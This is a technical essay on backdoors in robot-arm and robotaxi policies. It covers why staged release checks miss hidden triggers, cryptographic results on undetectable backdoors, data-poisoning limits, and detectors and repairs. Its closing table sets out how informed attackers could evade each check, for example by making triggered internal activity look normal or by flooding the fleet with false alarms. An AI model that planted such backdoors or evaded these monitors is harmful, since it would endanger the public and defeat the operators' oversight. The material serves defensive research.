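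Suppose the operator of such an arm owns 200 test objects, including the eggplant that triggers the backdoor, and puts five of them at random into each scene. The eggplant is then present in 2.5% of runs. If the attack works 80% of the time, 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the operator doesn't own an eggplant, no number of runs will reveal the backdoor. Testers would probably notice a robot picking up a knife, but a near miss of the kind SilentDrift produces would look like one more failure among the 15 or so that a policy with a 90% success rate has in 149 runs.

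Developers usually make tests for rare failures more efficient by concentrating on dangerous scenes. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that random testing may use almost all its runs on safe cases, when the useful ones are, for example, those where one car follows another so closely that sudden braking would cause a crash. But a trigger need not be dangerous in itself, so this approach gives engineers no reason to test harmless objects, such as an eggplant, that could be triggers.

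High scores on scenes without the trigger are also weak evidence that a policy has no backdoor, because a well-made backdoor doesn't change behaviour when the trigger is absent. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) examines backdoored robot policies in which the early layers process the scene normally and the deeper layers shift the model's attention to the trigger.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode covers far more miles than a canary stage, so it has the best chance of meeting a rare natural trigger. Over two weeks, the whole example fleet has a 47% chance of meeting a trigger that occurs once per 10 million miles.

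Whether shadow mode reveals the behaviour depends on the backdoor. If the candidate policy would brake hard or open the gripper as soon as the trigger appears, the log records a large disagreement with the deployed policy. A drift that starts at zero and builds up is harder to see, because the deployed policy keeps the real arm on course. If the trigger is an unusual arm position, it appears only if the deployed policy or a technician puts the arm there.

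Recognition is the weakest point, because the example fleet's reviewers have only about a 0.2% chance of seeing the triggered clip unless it leads to contact in simulation or gets a high risk score.

Shadow mode can sometimes expose the candidate policy to the attacker's own trigger, because the attacker had to show that trigger to the fleet to get it into the training data. If the team replays recordings from that period, the candidate may react to the trigger while the deployed policy does not. The team is unlikely to find those scenes by chance, however, since 100 staged events are a tiny part of a fleet's recordings.

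After the full release even this chance disappears, because the backdoored version becomes the deployed policy. A later candidate that inherits the backdoor will behave the same way, so engineers who look only for differences will see none in shadow mode or in a canary trial.

### The approval review and the canary stage

The approval review involves no further test runs. Reviewers see the results of the other checks, so a backdoor that left no trace in the tests will not appear in the material they review. They can still ask about things the tests do not cover, such as where the new training data came from.

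A canary car acts on the candidate's decisions, so any triggered backdoor can show its full effect, and riders, other drivers and the police may see it. The company may still not understand what happened. Waymo's engineers, for example, did not immediately connect the first known school bus event with the software fault.

Remote staff may not notice a hidden trigger if they rely on the robot to call them. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis depend on remote staff for unfamiliar scenes, and that this works only if the car can detect when it needs help. He adds that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in scenes they were not trained on. A backdoor may be worse, because the policy has been trained to respond to the trigger in a definite way and so may not request help.

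| Check | General loss | Common trigger | Natural trigger, once per 10 million miles | Attacker's own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, if the scenes include it | Only if an engineer happened to build the scene | Only by a lucky guess |
| Shadow mode, whole fleet, two weeks | Unreliable, because the candidate is not driving | Probably, if reviewers group clips by scene | 47% chance of meeting it | Not on live miles, possibly on old recordings |
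| Canary stages, 693,000 miles | Yes | Yes, if staff recognise it | 6.7% chance of meeting it | Only if the attacker acts early |

Several imperfect checks can together catch most ordinary faults. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a fault, only one fault in eight gets past all three. The checks are not independent for a hidden trigger, because they all mostly use scenes without it.

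### Whether staged release is enough

Staged release still limits the damage if the trigger appears early, whether by chance or because the attacker doesn't wait for the full release, since only 30 or 300 of the 3,000 cars can respond to it. It also delays a fleet-wide attack, because two weeks of shadow mode and four weeks of canary stages put at least six weeks between the end of training and the full release. An attacker who tries the trigger on a random car has a 1% chance of picking one with the new version in the first canary stage and a 10% chance in the second, and each attempt risks exposing the backdoor while few cars have it.

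An operator could reasonably say that these checks are enough. There is no documented case of a poisoned commercial fleet, and money spent looking for triggers can't be spent on making vehicles handle school buses correctly. Staged release is also worth having for other reasons, so its protection against backdoors adds no cost.

The argument is sound as far as the damage from an early trigger goes. It is weaker on time, because waiting six weeks costs a patient attacker almost nothing. The larger problem is what people conclude from a clean rollout. Suppose a release team thinks there is a 1% chance that a candidate has a backdoor, and the canary stages pass without incident:

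- If the trigger is the common one in the delivery van example, with *d* at 0.02, the chance should now be almost zero.
- If the trigger occurs once per 10 million miles, it should fall only from 1% to 0.93%, even if staff would notice every encounter.
- If the attacker is holding the trigger back, it should stay at 1%.

A report of 693,000 miles without a serious event looks the same in all three cases. A reader who takes it as evidence against a backdoor is falsely reassured and may decide that no further check is needed.

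A company can be more confident in an update than the evidence justifies, even when everybody knows which scene to test. When Waymo announced its school bus recall, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that it would not suspend service in school districts as Texas authorities had asked. The question was still open eleven months later, when Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported on NHTSA's recall query. Both sides could at least count encounters with school buses, which is impossible with a trigger nobody knows about.

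Staged release is worth keeping because it limits harm, but it should not count as evidence that an update has no trigger chosen by an attacker. The release report can show this by listing the chance that the checks would have caught each kind of corruption.

### A proof that testing can fail completely

So far the difficulty has been practical, because testers don't know which scene to try. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can make the difficulty fundamental. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications, but this misses wrong behaviour on rare inputs, and the company can choose which rare inputs trigger it.

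Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check:

1. The trainer creates a secret key and a public key.
2. The trainer adds a small component to the finished model, which reads part of every input as a possible signature and checks it with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the original model answers as usual.
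4. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model and gives whatever answer the attacker wants.

Someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly distinguish it from the original, because finding a single input on which the two differ would mean forging a signature. In the detection formula, *p* is effectively zero for everyone except the attacker, however many tests they run. The result holds for any training procedure, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe. Retraining may not remove the backdoor either, because the added component never fires on ordinary data, so in most natural versions of the construction the training gets no signal to change it.

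A tester who inspects the model's internals might still spot the extra component. The second construction removes that possibility for some simple networks whose single hidden layer the trainer fills with random numbers and never adjusts. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with those numbers. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can distinguish this network from an honest one, even with all its weights and the training data. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding one secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern.

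The attack is harder to carry out on a robot. A 2,048-bit signature fits into the least significant digits of a camera image, but a camera pointed at a printed sign would not reproduce those digits exactly. The attacker would need either access to the camera feed or an encoding that tolerates errors, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the signature-based backdoor less fragile.

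### What later work changed

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the attack to more kinds of network, but even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled code, and the method is far too slow for practical use. Another follow-up, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), plants backdoors in deep networks that are almost impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power. These backdoors work differently, making the network treat two very different inputs as nearly the same. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and limits on how sharply the later layers can react, conditions that a robot policy fine-tuned from a downloaded model does not normally meet.

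Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based version of the 2022 construction. Someone without the secret key can find small input changes that fool the network even more effectively than the backdoor does, so the backdoor stays hidden but gives the attacker little advantage over others. They also describe two 2026 papers that bring hidden backdoors closer to practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the idea to already trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports backdoors in modern classifiers that withstand several defences.

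In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can detect backdoors in general without some assumption about the attacker, except when the set of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still work in specific settings, so a release team has to decide which attackers it is testing for.

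### Why someone staging scenes is a weaker attacker

The malicious trainer in these proofs can write the weights directly or choose the random numbers. Someone who parks a van in front of a robotaxi can do neither, so they are limited to backdoors that the company's own training can learn from examples.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. If training can learn the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check.

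Kaneko tested this on four language models with secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the value at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with equally many examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new ones both the attackers and the defenders did no better than chance.

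The defender needs examples of the trigger, but a release team usually has none before an attack, so the proof does not raise *p* in any of the release checks. Access to the model's weights can partly make up for this. Kaneko used an existing method to search a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the rule required one or two phrases together, the method worked about as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten the method usually failed.

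The experiments used text, so they provide little evidence of how well a search would work on objects in a camera image. The proof also does not cover attacks with honest labels, such as the billboards of Patel and colleagues, because the attacker's information enters through the scenes. Even so, an operator that trains its own policy and worries mainly about staged scenes is not facing the attacker of the 2022 theorem, though one that starts from somebody else's weights may be.

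Two replies to the theorem do not try to find the backdoor before release. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) removes backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 5 + 7, the user picks a random number, asks for 5 plus that number and 7 minus that number, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. The program never receives the original question, and repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper's defences build on the same idea, and the proofs require the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody knows of such a structure for driving or grasping.

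Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who judges a single input while the model is in use. This removes the problem of *p*, because the defender only has to act when the trigger is there. They proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed if the backdoor changes a small enough share of the model's answers, and that for some complex models no efficient defence exists, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The first result also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker can choose it, as someone who brings an object to the roadside can, an undetectable backdoor becomes possible again.

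## Extra checks that look for hidden triggers

Ordinary release checks miss hidden triggers mainly because the triggers are absent while the checks run. An operator can improve the odds of catching one before release by including likely triggers in its tests. It can also monitor each machine in service, when the attacker has to show the trigger. The pre-release checks described here are still proposals for robot fleets, although researchers have tested parts of some of them. Several of the in-service checks have worked on real robot arms.

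### Replaying the newly added data

An attacker who poisons training data usually has to include the trigger in that data. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, planted backdoors in policies for two commercial factory arms this way. They added an ordinary workshop object to the edge of the scene in five demonstrations, a tenth of the set, and changed part of the recorded movement so that the arm dropped what it was lifting. When the object was in view, the attack worked in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs.

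A release team can use this to look for the trigger:

1. Collect every clip that has entered the training set since the last release.
2. Run the candidate policy and the deployed policy over each clip from start to finish.
3. Rank the disagreements as in shadow mode, keeping each city, operator and supplier separate.
4. List the objects, places and vehicles in the highest-ranked clips and count how often each appears in the rest of the data.
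5. Remove a suspicious object from the clip and run both policies again.

If 100 of the 10,000 new episodes are poisoned, the trigger appears in 1% of the replayed clips but may not appear in any of the live miles. The replay takes little computing time. At 20 seconds per clip, running both policies over all 10,000 clips takes 111 hours at normal speed, or just over an hour on 100 machines.

The results are harder to interpret, because the company probably selected many of the new clips for being ones the deployed policy handled badly, and a good candidate should disagree with it on those. Suppose the policies disagree on 2,000 of the 9,900 honest clips and 80 of the 100 poisoned ones. A reviewer who watches 100 of these 2,080 clips has a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned clip, but may see only a car driving through a junction with a sign beside it. The count in step 4 matters more,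 because a sign that appears in 80 of the disagreements and almost nowhere else is suspicious.

Replay has three blind spots:

- If the deployed policy already has the backdoor, the two policies will agree. The team should therefore also compare the candidate with a much older version that it trusts.
- If the poison came with a downloaded model, the trigger may not be in the company's own data at all.
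- If the recorded behaviour is correct, as in the billboard attack of Patel and colleagues, both policies will make the right choice on every clip. The harm appears only when the attacker swaps the pictures.

### Retraining without one source

A team can also train a second candidate without the data from one source, such as a city, a human operator or a group of vehicles, and run both candidates on that source's clips. The code and the rest of the data are the same, so a large difference probably comes from the missing source. Comparing the candidate with the deployed policy is less precise, because any change since the last release can cause a difference.

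Random variation between training runs also causes differences, as Cowling's four copies of one arm policy showed. The team should therefore train the full candidate at least twice to see how much models trained with the same recipe differ. Several runs also help because a backdoor may form in only some of them.

An operator with 20 sources needs 20 extra training runs per release, so it makes sense to start with new sources and those that outsiders can easily influence. Leaving out a source also removes legitimate skills. A policy trained without data from Atlanta will drive worse there, and reviewers have to distinguish that loss from the effect of a learned reaction to one object.

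### Training on separate partitions

Some methods guarantee mathematically that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change a decision. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed rule to assign each recording to one partition, trains a small policy on each partition, and has the policies vote on every action. One poisoned recording can therefore corrupt at most one policy.

Suppose 50 policies vote, with 40 for braking and 10 for continuing. Each corrupted policy can narrow the 30-vote gap by two, by switching its vote from braking to continuing. Fourteen poisoned recordings can corrupt at most 14 policies, which leaves a gap of at least two, so the car still brakes. In general, a decision is safe from *K* poisoned recordings if the gap is larger than 2*K*. This holds even when the trigger is in view, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

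The guarantee is too weak for the running example. If the rule spreads 100 poisoned episodes at random over 50 partitions, about 43 partitions will contain at least one. To withstand all 100, the method would need a gap of more than 200 votes, so at least 201 policies would have to agree, each trained on about 50 episodes. Wu and colleagues tested the method on two video games and a simple highway simulation. They warn users not to rely on it when an attacker can change many recordings or the training algorithm.

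Partitioning the training data by place might suit a fleet better. If each policy trained on a different district, an attacker who worked in one district could corrupt only one vote, however many scenes they staged there. But each policy might vote badly outside its own district.

Voting also requires a fixed list of actions, and a driving policy outputs a path. If half the policies steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average goes straight into it. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cover continuous actions by adding noise during training, a technique from privacy research. The noise limits how much a few recordings can affect the trained policy. Their bound on overall performance is:

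*J*<sub>poisoned</sub> ≥ e<sup>−*ε*</sup> (*J*<sub>clean</sub> − *bδ*)

*J* is the average reward the policy earns, *b* is the highest possible reward, and *ε* and *δ* measure how much the poisoned recordings can affect the result. More noise makes *ε* smaller. If *ε* is 0.69 and *δ* is close to zero, a poisoned policy earns at least half the average reward it would have earned without poisoning.

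Liu and colleagues guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the data is poisoned, whereas earlier work could tolerate only 0.008%. This is a large advance, but a robot that completes 94% of its tasks could still fall to 47%. A backdoor also leaves average performance almost unchanged until the trigger appears, so a bound on the average is little help in detecting one. Liu and colleagues' guarantees for individual decisions are more relevant to backdoors.

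### Adding and removing objects in recorded scenes

Engineers can test a suspected trigger by editing it into ordinary recordings, or out of suspicious ones, and checking whether the policy's action changes abruptly. Removing an object can also expose a billboard attack, because a policy that has learned to rely on the billboard's pictures should do worse without them.

Image models have made such edits easier. *World-Gymnast* (2026) used one to add random objects to recorded frames of robot tasks, and found that a policy trained with these frames was harder to distract and did better on the original tasks. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) prompted an image model to add objects without moving anything already in the scene. Both papers studied distraction and did not look for backdoors.

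Clean policies also react to irrelevant changes. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people label each scene in Waymo's public driving data, marking every road user that affected the driver's behaviour. On average, only 13% of road users were marked by at least one person. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran models that predict the car's path. The prediction error changed by 25% to 38%. It changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few.

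A team therefore has to compare edits with each other and not treat every change as an alarm:

1. Choose 200 objects, starting with those that appear in the new training clips.
2. Insert each one into 50 ordinary scenes, at four positions in each scene.
3. Run both policies on the original and edited scenes.
4. Count, for each object, how many edits change the candidate's action but not the deployed policy's.

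Suppose 5% of harmless edits change the action. Each object is tested with 200 edits, so a harmless object causes about 10 changes. A trigger that works 80% of the time, but only in one of the four positions, causes about 48. The team needs to test several positions because some backdoors, such as DropVLA's, depend heavily on where the trigger appears.

Processing the 40,000 edited images would take about 111 hours at 10 seconds each. Testing cars with lidar and radar takes more work, because the object must appear consistently in every sensor's data. The team can also add slight random errors to the recorded positions of road users, as *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) did to imitate sensor noise, to measure how much the output changes without good reason.

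The check can find only triggers that the team thinks to insert. If the attacker chose from 10,000 kinds of object, a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including the right one, so the new training clips are the best place to start. Some triggers are not objects. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own history, so adding objects to a scene would not have revealed it. Robots controlled by language models carried out the attacker's command in 9 or 10 of every 10 triggered trials.

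### Planting a harmless backdoor

An operator can measure its defences by planting a backdoor in one of its own updates. A small group outside the release team chooses a trigger and a harmless response, such as an arm pausing for half a second when a yellow cup is in view. The group poisons a copy of the training data, trains a candidate model on it and submits the model to the normal release process among ordinary candidates. The release team should not know which candidates contain a backdoor, or it will search harder than usual.

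The detection rate is uncertain unless the group repeats the exercise many times. If the team finds 3 of 10 planted backdoors, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Finding 12 of 40 narrows the range to about 17% to 47%. Each trial requires a training run, a full set of tests and the reviewers' time, so many operators could run only a few a year.

The exercise can also show how many poisoned episodes it takes to create a backdoor through the operator's own training. The group can plant 1, 10 and 100 poisoned episodes in sets of 10,000 and see which produce a working backdoor. The published experiments on small datasets leave this open. The group can also stage scenes in front of the company's own cars to measure what share of the scenes the selection software picks up.

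A backdoor planted for a test still works, so the operator must keep the poisoned data and policy away from the normal training set and the fleet. The operator can sign the test policy with a key that working machines reject. The test can then include the canary stage only at a closed site. The measured detection rate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, and a skilled attacker may hide theirs better.

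### Reading the policy's internal activity

Once a robot is in service, a detector no longer has to guess the trigger, because the attacker must present it to set off the hidden behaviour. *TMT*, a pair of detectors released in October 2026, learns what the policy's internal activity looks like in normal runs and raises an alarm when the activity looks different. It needs access to the policy's internal signals, but no examples of triggered runs.

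The input detector examines the tokens, the lists of numbers into which the policy converts the camera image and the instruction. To fit it, the researchers mix the tokens *X* from normal runs with random noise *ε* and train a small network to predict *ε* − *X* from the mixture. The network also receives the average of the previous step's tokens, which tells it what the robot has just seen. When the input contains no noise, the best prediction is −*X*, because the noise averages zero. The score measures how far the network's prediction *f*(*X*) is from that:

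*s* = ‖*X* + *f*(*X*)‖² ÷ *Nd*

*N* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of each. A familiar scene scores low. An unfamiliar one should score high.

The layer detector learns from normal runs to predict how tokens change between neighbouring layers of the main network. Its score is the average error on the tokens it predicts worst, measured at one chosen pair of layers. Either detector can raise the alarm, and the researchers set both thresholds using only normal runs.

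They fitted the detectors on normal runs of three tasks from LIBERO's Long suite and tested them on the other seven. They also ran a version fitted on all the tasks:

| Attack | New tasks: triggered runs caught | New tasks: normal runs with a false alarm | New tasks: average delay | Familiar tasks: triggered runs caught | Familiar tasks: normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 steps | 100% | 1.6% |
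| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 steps | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 steps | 100% | 1.25% |

A step here is one request to the policy for new movements. A delay of nearly six steps could be too long for DropVLA, because the gripper may already have opened.

The results for new tasks depend on how the researchers chose the pair of layers to monitor. They waited until the input detector flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task, checked that the layer detector also found it abnormal, and picked the pair with the largest deviation. They therefore chose the pair using a run that contained the same backdoor they later tested for. If a robot first encountered the trigger on a new task, the operator would have to rely mainly on the input detector, which on its own caught only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. Fitting on every task the robot performs is much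 safer, and a warehouse with a short list of tasks can do that more easily than a robotaxi company.

The researchers also tested TMT on a real arm with four pick-and-place tasks, using a π0.5 policy poisoned with GoBA. They fitted it on normal runs of two tasks and tested it on the other two, with 30 runs per task. It caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms. But a much simpler detector that looked only at the robot's own state did equally well, so the test was probably easy, because an arm that reaches for the wrong object moves in an unusual way. With only 60 normal runs, the true false alarm rate could also still be almost 5%.

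An operator has to refit the detectors after every retraining, because the policy's internal activity changes. It also has to be sure that the normal runs are free of the trigger, or the detectors will learn to treat it as normal. Runs in the company's own lab, with objects it bought itself, are the safest choice. The detectors can also score the new training clips before release, which could make the replay check much more efficient.

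### The false alarm load

If a fleet performs 10,000 tasks a day, a false alarm rate of 0.57% produces 57 alarms a day and a rate of 8.57% produces 857. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing 57 takes under 5 hours and reviewing 857 takes about 71 hours, which would require 12 people working six hours each.

Most alarms would be false even during an attack. Suppose an attacker triggers the backdoor in 10 tasks a day. With the GoBA figures, TMT would catch about 8 of them, and fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. With the BadVLA figures, it would catch all 10, and about 15% of alarms would be real. Without an attack, every alarm is false, and staff who see only false alarms for months may stop checking them carefully.

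These rates are also uncertain. The 0.57% corresponds to 2 alarms in 350 runs, assuming 50 runs for each of the seven new tasks, and the true rate could be as high as 2%, or 200 alarms a day. An operator can easily measure its own rate, because this takes only normal runs and the example fleet performs 10,000 a day. It should use runs of its own task length, since a longer run gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm.

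Grouping alarms by place or object reduces the work. Reviewers can start with the places or objects that set off several alarms, because harmless alarms should be more scattered. The machine's response in the meantime should depend on the risk. A robot arm can stop and keep hold of the object while someone checks the picture. A robotaxi that stops in a junction creates a new danger, so slowing down, alerting remote staff and saving the recording may be better.

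### Removing the trigger from the image

Some detectors also try to keep the robot working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the policy's uncertainty is nearly uniform across the image, a pattern found in two attacks when a trigger was in view. If so, the software searches for a small region, at most about 6% of the image, whose removal returns the policy's activity to normal. It fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the edited image to the policy.

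In simulation, this defence cut BadVLA's average attack success from 100% to 7%, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs. It worked slightly better against INFUSE, an attack designed to survive retraining on clean data. On a real arm poisoned with BadVLA, the trigger cut success on each of two tasks to 1 in 30 attempts. With the defence and the trigger present, the arm completed 15 of 30 attempts at putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 of 30 at a block task, close to the 17 and 28 it managed without the trigger.

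The method did much worse against other attacks. *TMT* tested it on GoBA in new tasks, where it caught 18% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 51% of normal ones. The paper was comparing the detector with its own method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a detector built around one kind of attack may not recognise another.

Two similar methods have also worked on real robots. *When Attention Betrays* reports that its software reduced attack success from at least 90% to between 3% and 13% on four tasks. With one of the policies, the software then recovered the correct action in about 74% of triggered cases. A red bottle cap that suited the scene was a harder trigger to remove than a checkerboard. Zhang and colleagues erase suspicious areas only in the background. With this defence, their arm completed all five triggered runs, though five runs are too few to show how reliable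 the defence is. It slowed production on a small onboard computer from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes.

Editing the image is riskier on a road than on a workbench. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a trigger and paints over them, the policy will drive as if the road were clear. A car should use this kind of detector only to raise an alarm.

### Repairing the policy

Once an operator has found a trigger, it can try to train the policy not to react to it. The method in *TMT* is called self-distillation, and it needs no clean policy to copy:

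1. Make a frozen copy of the backdoored policy, the teacher, and a second copy to retrain, the student.
2. Set up each scene twice, once without the trigger and once with it.
3. Let the teacher choose actions from the scene without the trigger, and carry out the same actions in both.
4. Train the student to produce the teacher's action in both versions of the scene.

The teacher behaves well when the trigger is absent, so the student learns to behave the same way when it is present.

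| Attack | Success without trigger, before → after | Success with trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0% → 95.5% |

These results are preliminary and come from simulation. The method requires scenes with the trigger, so it cannot help an operator that has had an alarm but has not found the cause. A second backdoor with a different trigger could also survive, because the student starts from the poisoned weights. Retraining from an older, clean version avoids that problem.

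Further training on clean data alone is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues tried three amounts of it, and the attack still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 runs. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a newer method that needs only 64 clean examples. The method briefly trains a copy of the model on them, then uses that copy to find and remove the directions in the weights that carry the backdoor. It worked on every model and attack tested, while ordinary clean training either left most attacks working or badly damaged the model. The tests used models that answer questions about images or describe them, so the method still needs to be tested on robots.

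### Checking each planned action independently

Another kind of safeguard checks the policy's planned actions instead of looking for the trigger. Waymo's onboard validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that single-network systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo benefits commercially from that argument, but a separate check is still a sensible defence.

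Such a layer could stop a backdoor that steers the car towards a cyclist, through a red light or far above the speed limit. It cannot easily stop harm done through permitted actions, such as stopping for no reason in a quiet street or taking a passenger to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues point out that limits on position, speed and force would also allow a robot arm to drop a workpiece, insert a battery the wrong way round or put an object in the wrong container.

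A warehouse can check some of these outcomes without relying on the policy. A barcode scanner at the packing station would catch the wrong object in GoBA's attack, and a scale would catch a missing one. These checks find the harm only after the robot has moved, so they can't stop a bottle from falling.

The validation layer also has to recognise the hazard. According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating it, so one defect could affect both. In spring 2026, the layer did not stop Waymo's cars from driving into closed freeway lanes when the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones. If poisoned data taught a shared vision system to overlook an object, a layer relying on that system would approve a path through the object. A check that uses lidar distances directly would be more independent.

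A world model is a weaker choice for this check. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes a robot that uses one to predict the results of several plans and pick the best. Objects missing from the model's training data, such as a teapot, made its predictions unreliable. A trigger may well be an unfamiliar object, so the check could fail when a trigger is present.

### Attackers who know about the checks

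| Check | Evidence so far | How an informed attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying new data | Proposal | Stage scenes where the recorded behaviour is correct, or spread the poison over many releases |
| Retraining without a source | Proposal | Stage the same scenes in several cities |
| Voting by partition | Video games and a simple driving simulation | Poison more recordings than the guarantee covers |
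| Editing objects in scenes | Researchers have edited robot and driving data, but to study distraction | Use a pattern of movement, a robot state or a combination of objects |
| Planting a backdoor | Proposal as a test of a release process | Use a type of backdoor the operator has not planted |
| Reading internal activity | Simulation and real arms | Train the policy so that triggered activity looks normal |
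| Removing the trigger from the image | Simulation and real arms | Put the trigger on the object the robot has to handle |
| Checking planned actions | Waymo uses it on the road, without published results against backdoors | Choose harm that stays within the limits |

How well an attacker can make the policy's internal activity look normal depends on their access. Someone who stages scenes in the street would struggle, because they cannot see the detector or change how the policy trains. A supplier who trains the policy could do it by penalising unusual activity during training. Fu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who imitate normal activity from their claims, and the attacks used to test TMT date from 2025, before TMT existed.

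Avoiding the pre-release checks also creates risks for the attacker. Poisoned data spread over ten releases makes up a smaller share of each one and may fail to plant the backdoor. Staging scenes in five cities takes more people and more visits, which increases the chance that somebody notices.

An outsider can also attack the alarm system. Leaving odd objects where robots work may produce hundreds of false alarms, and an operator that raises the threshold in response will miss more real triggers. If every alarm stops a robot, the attacker can halt the fleet without a backdoor. The operator should therefore investigate a sudden rise in alarms as a possible attack before changing the threshold.
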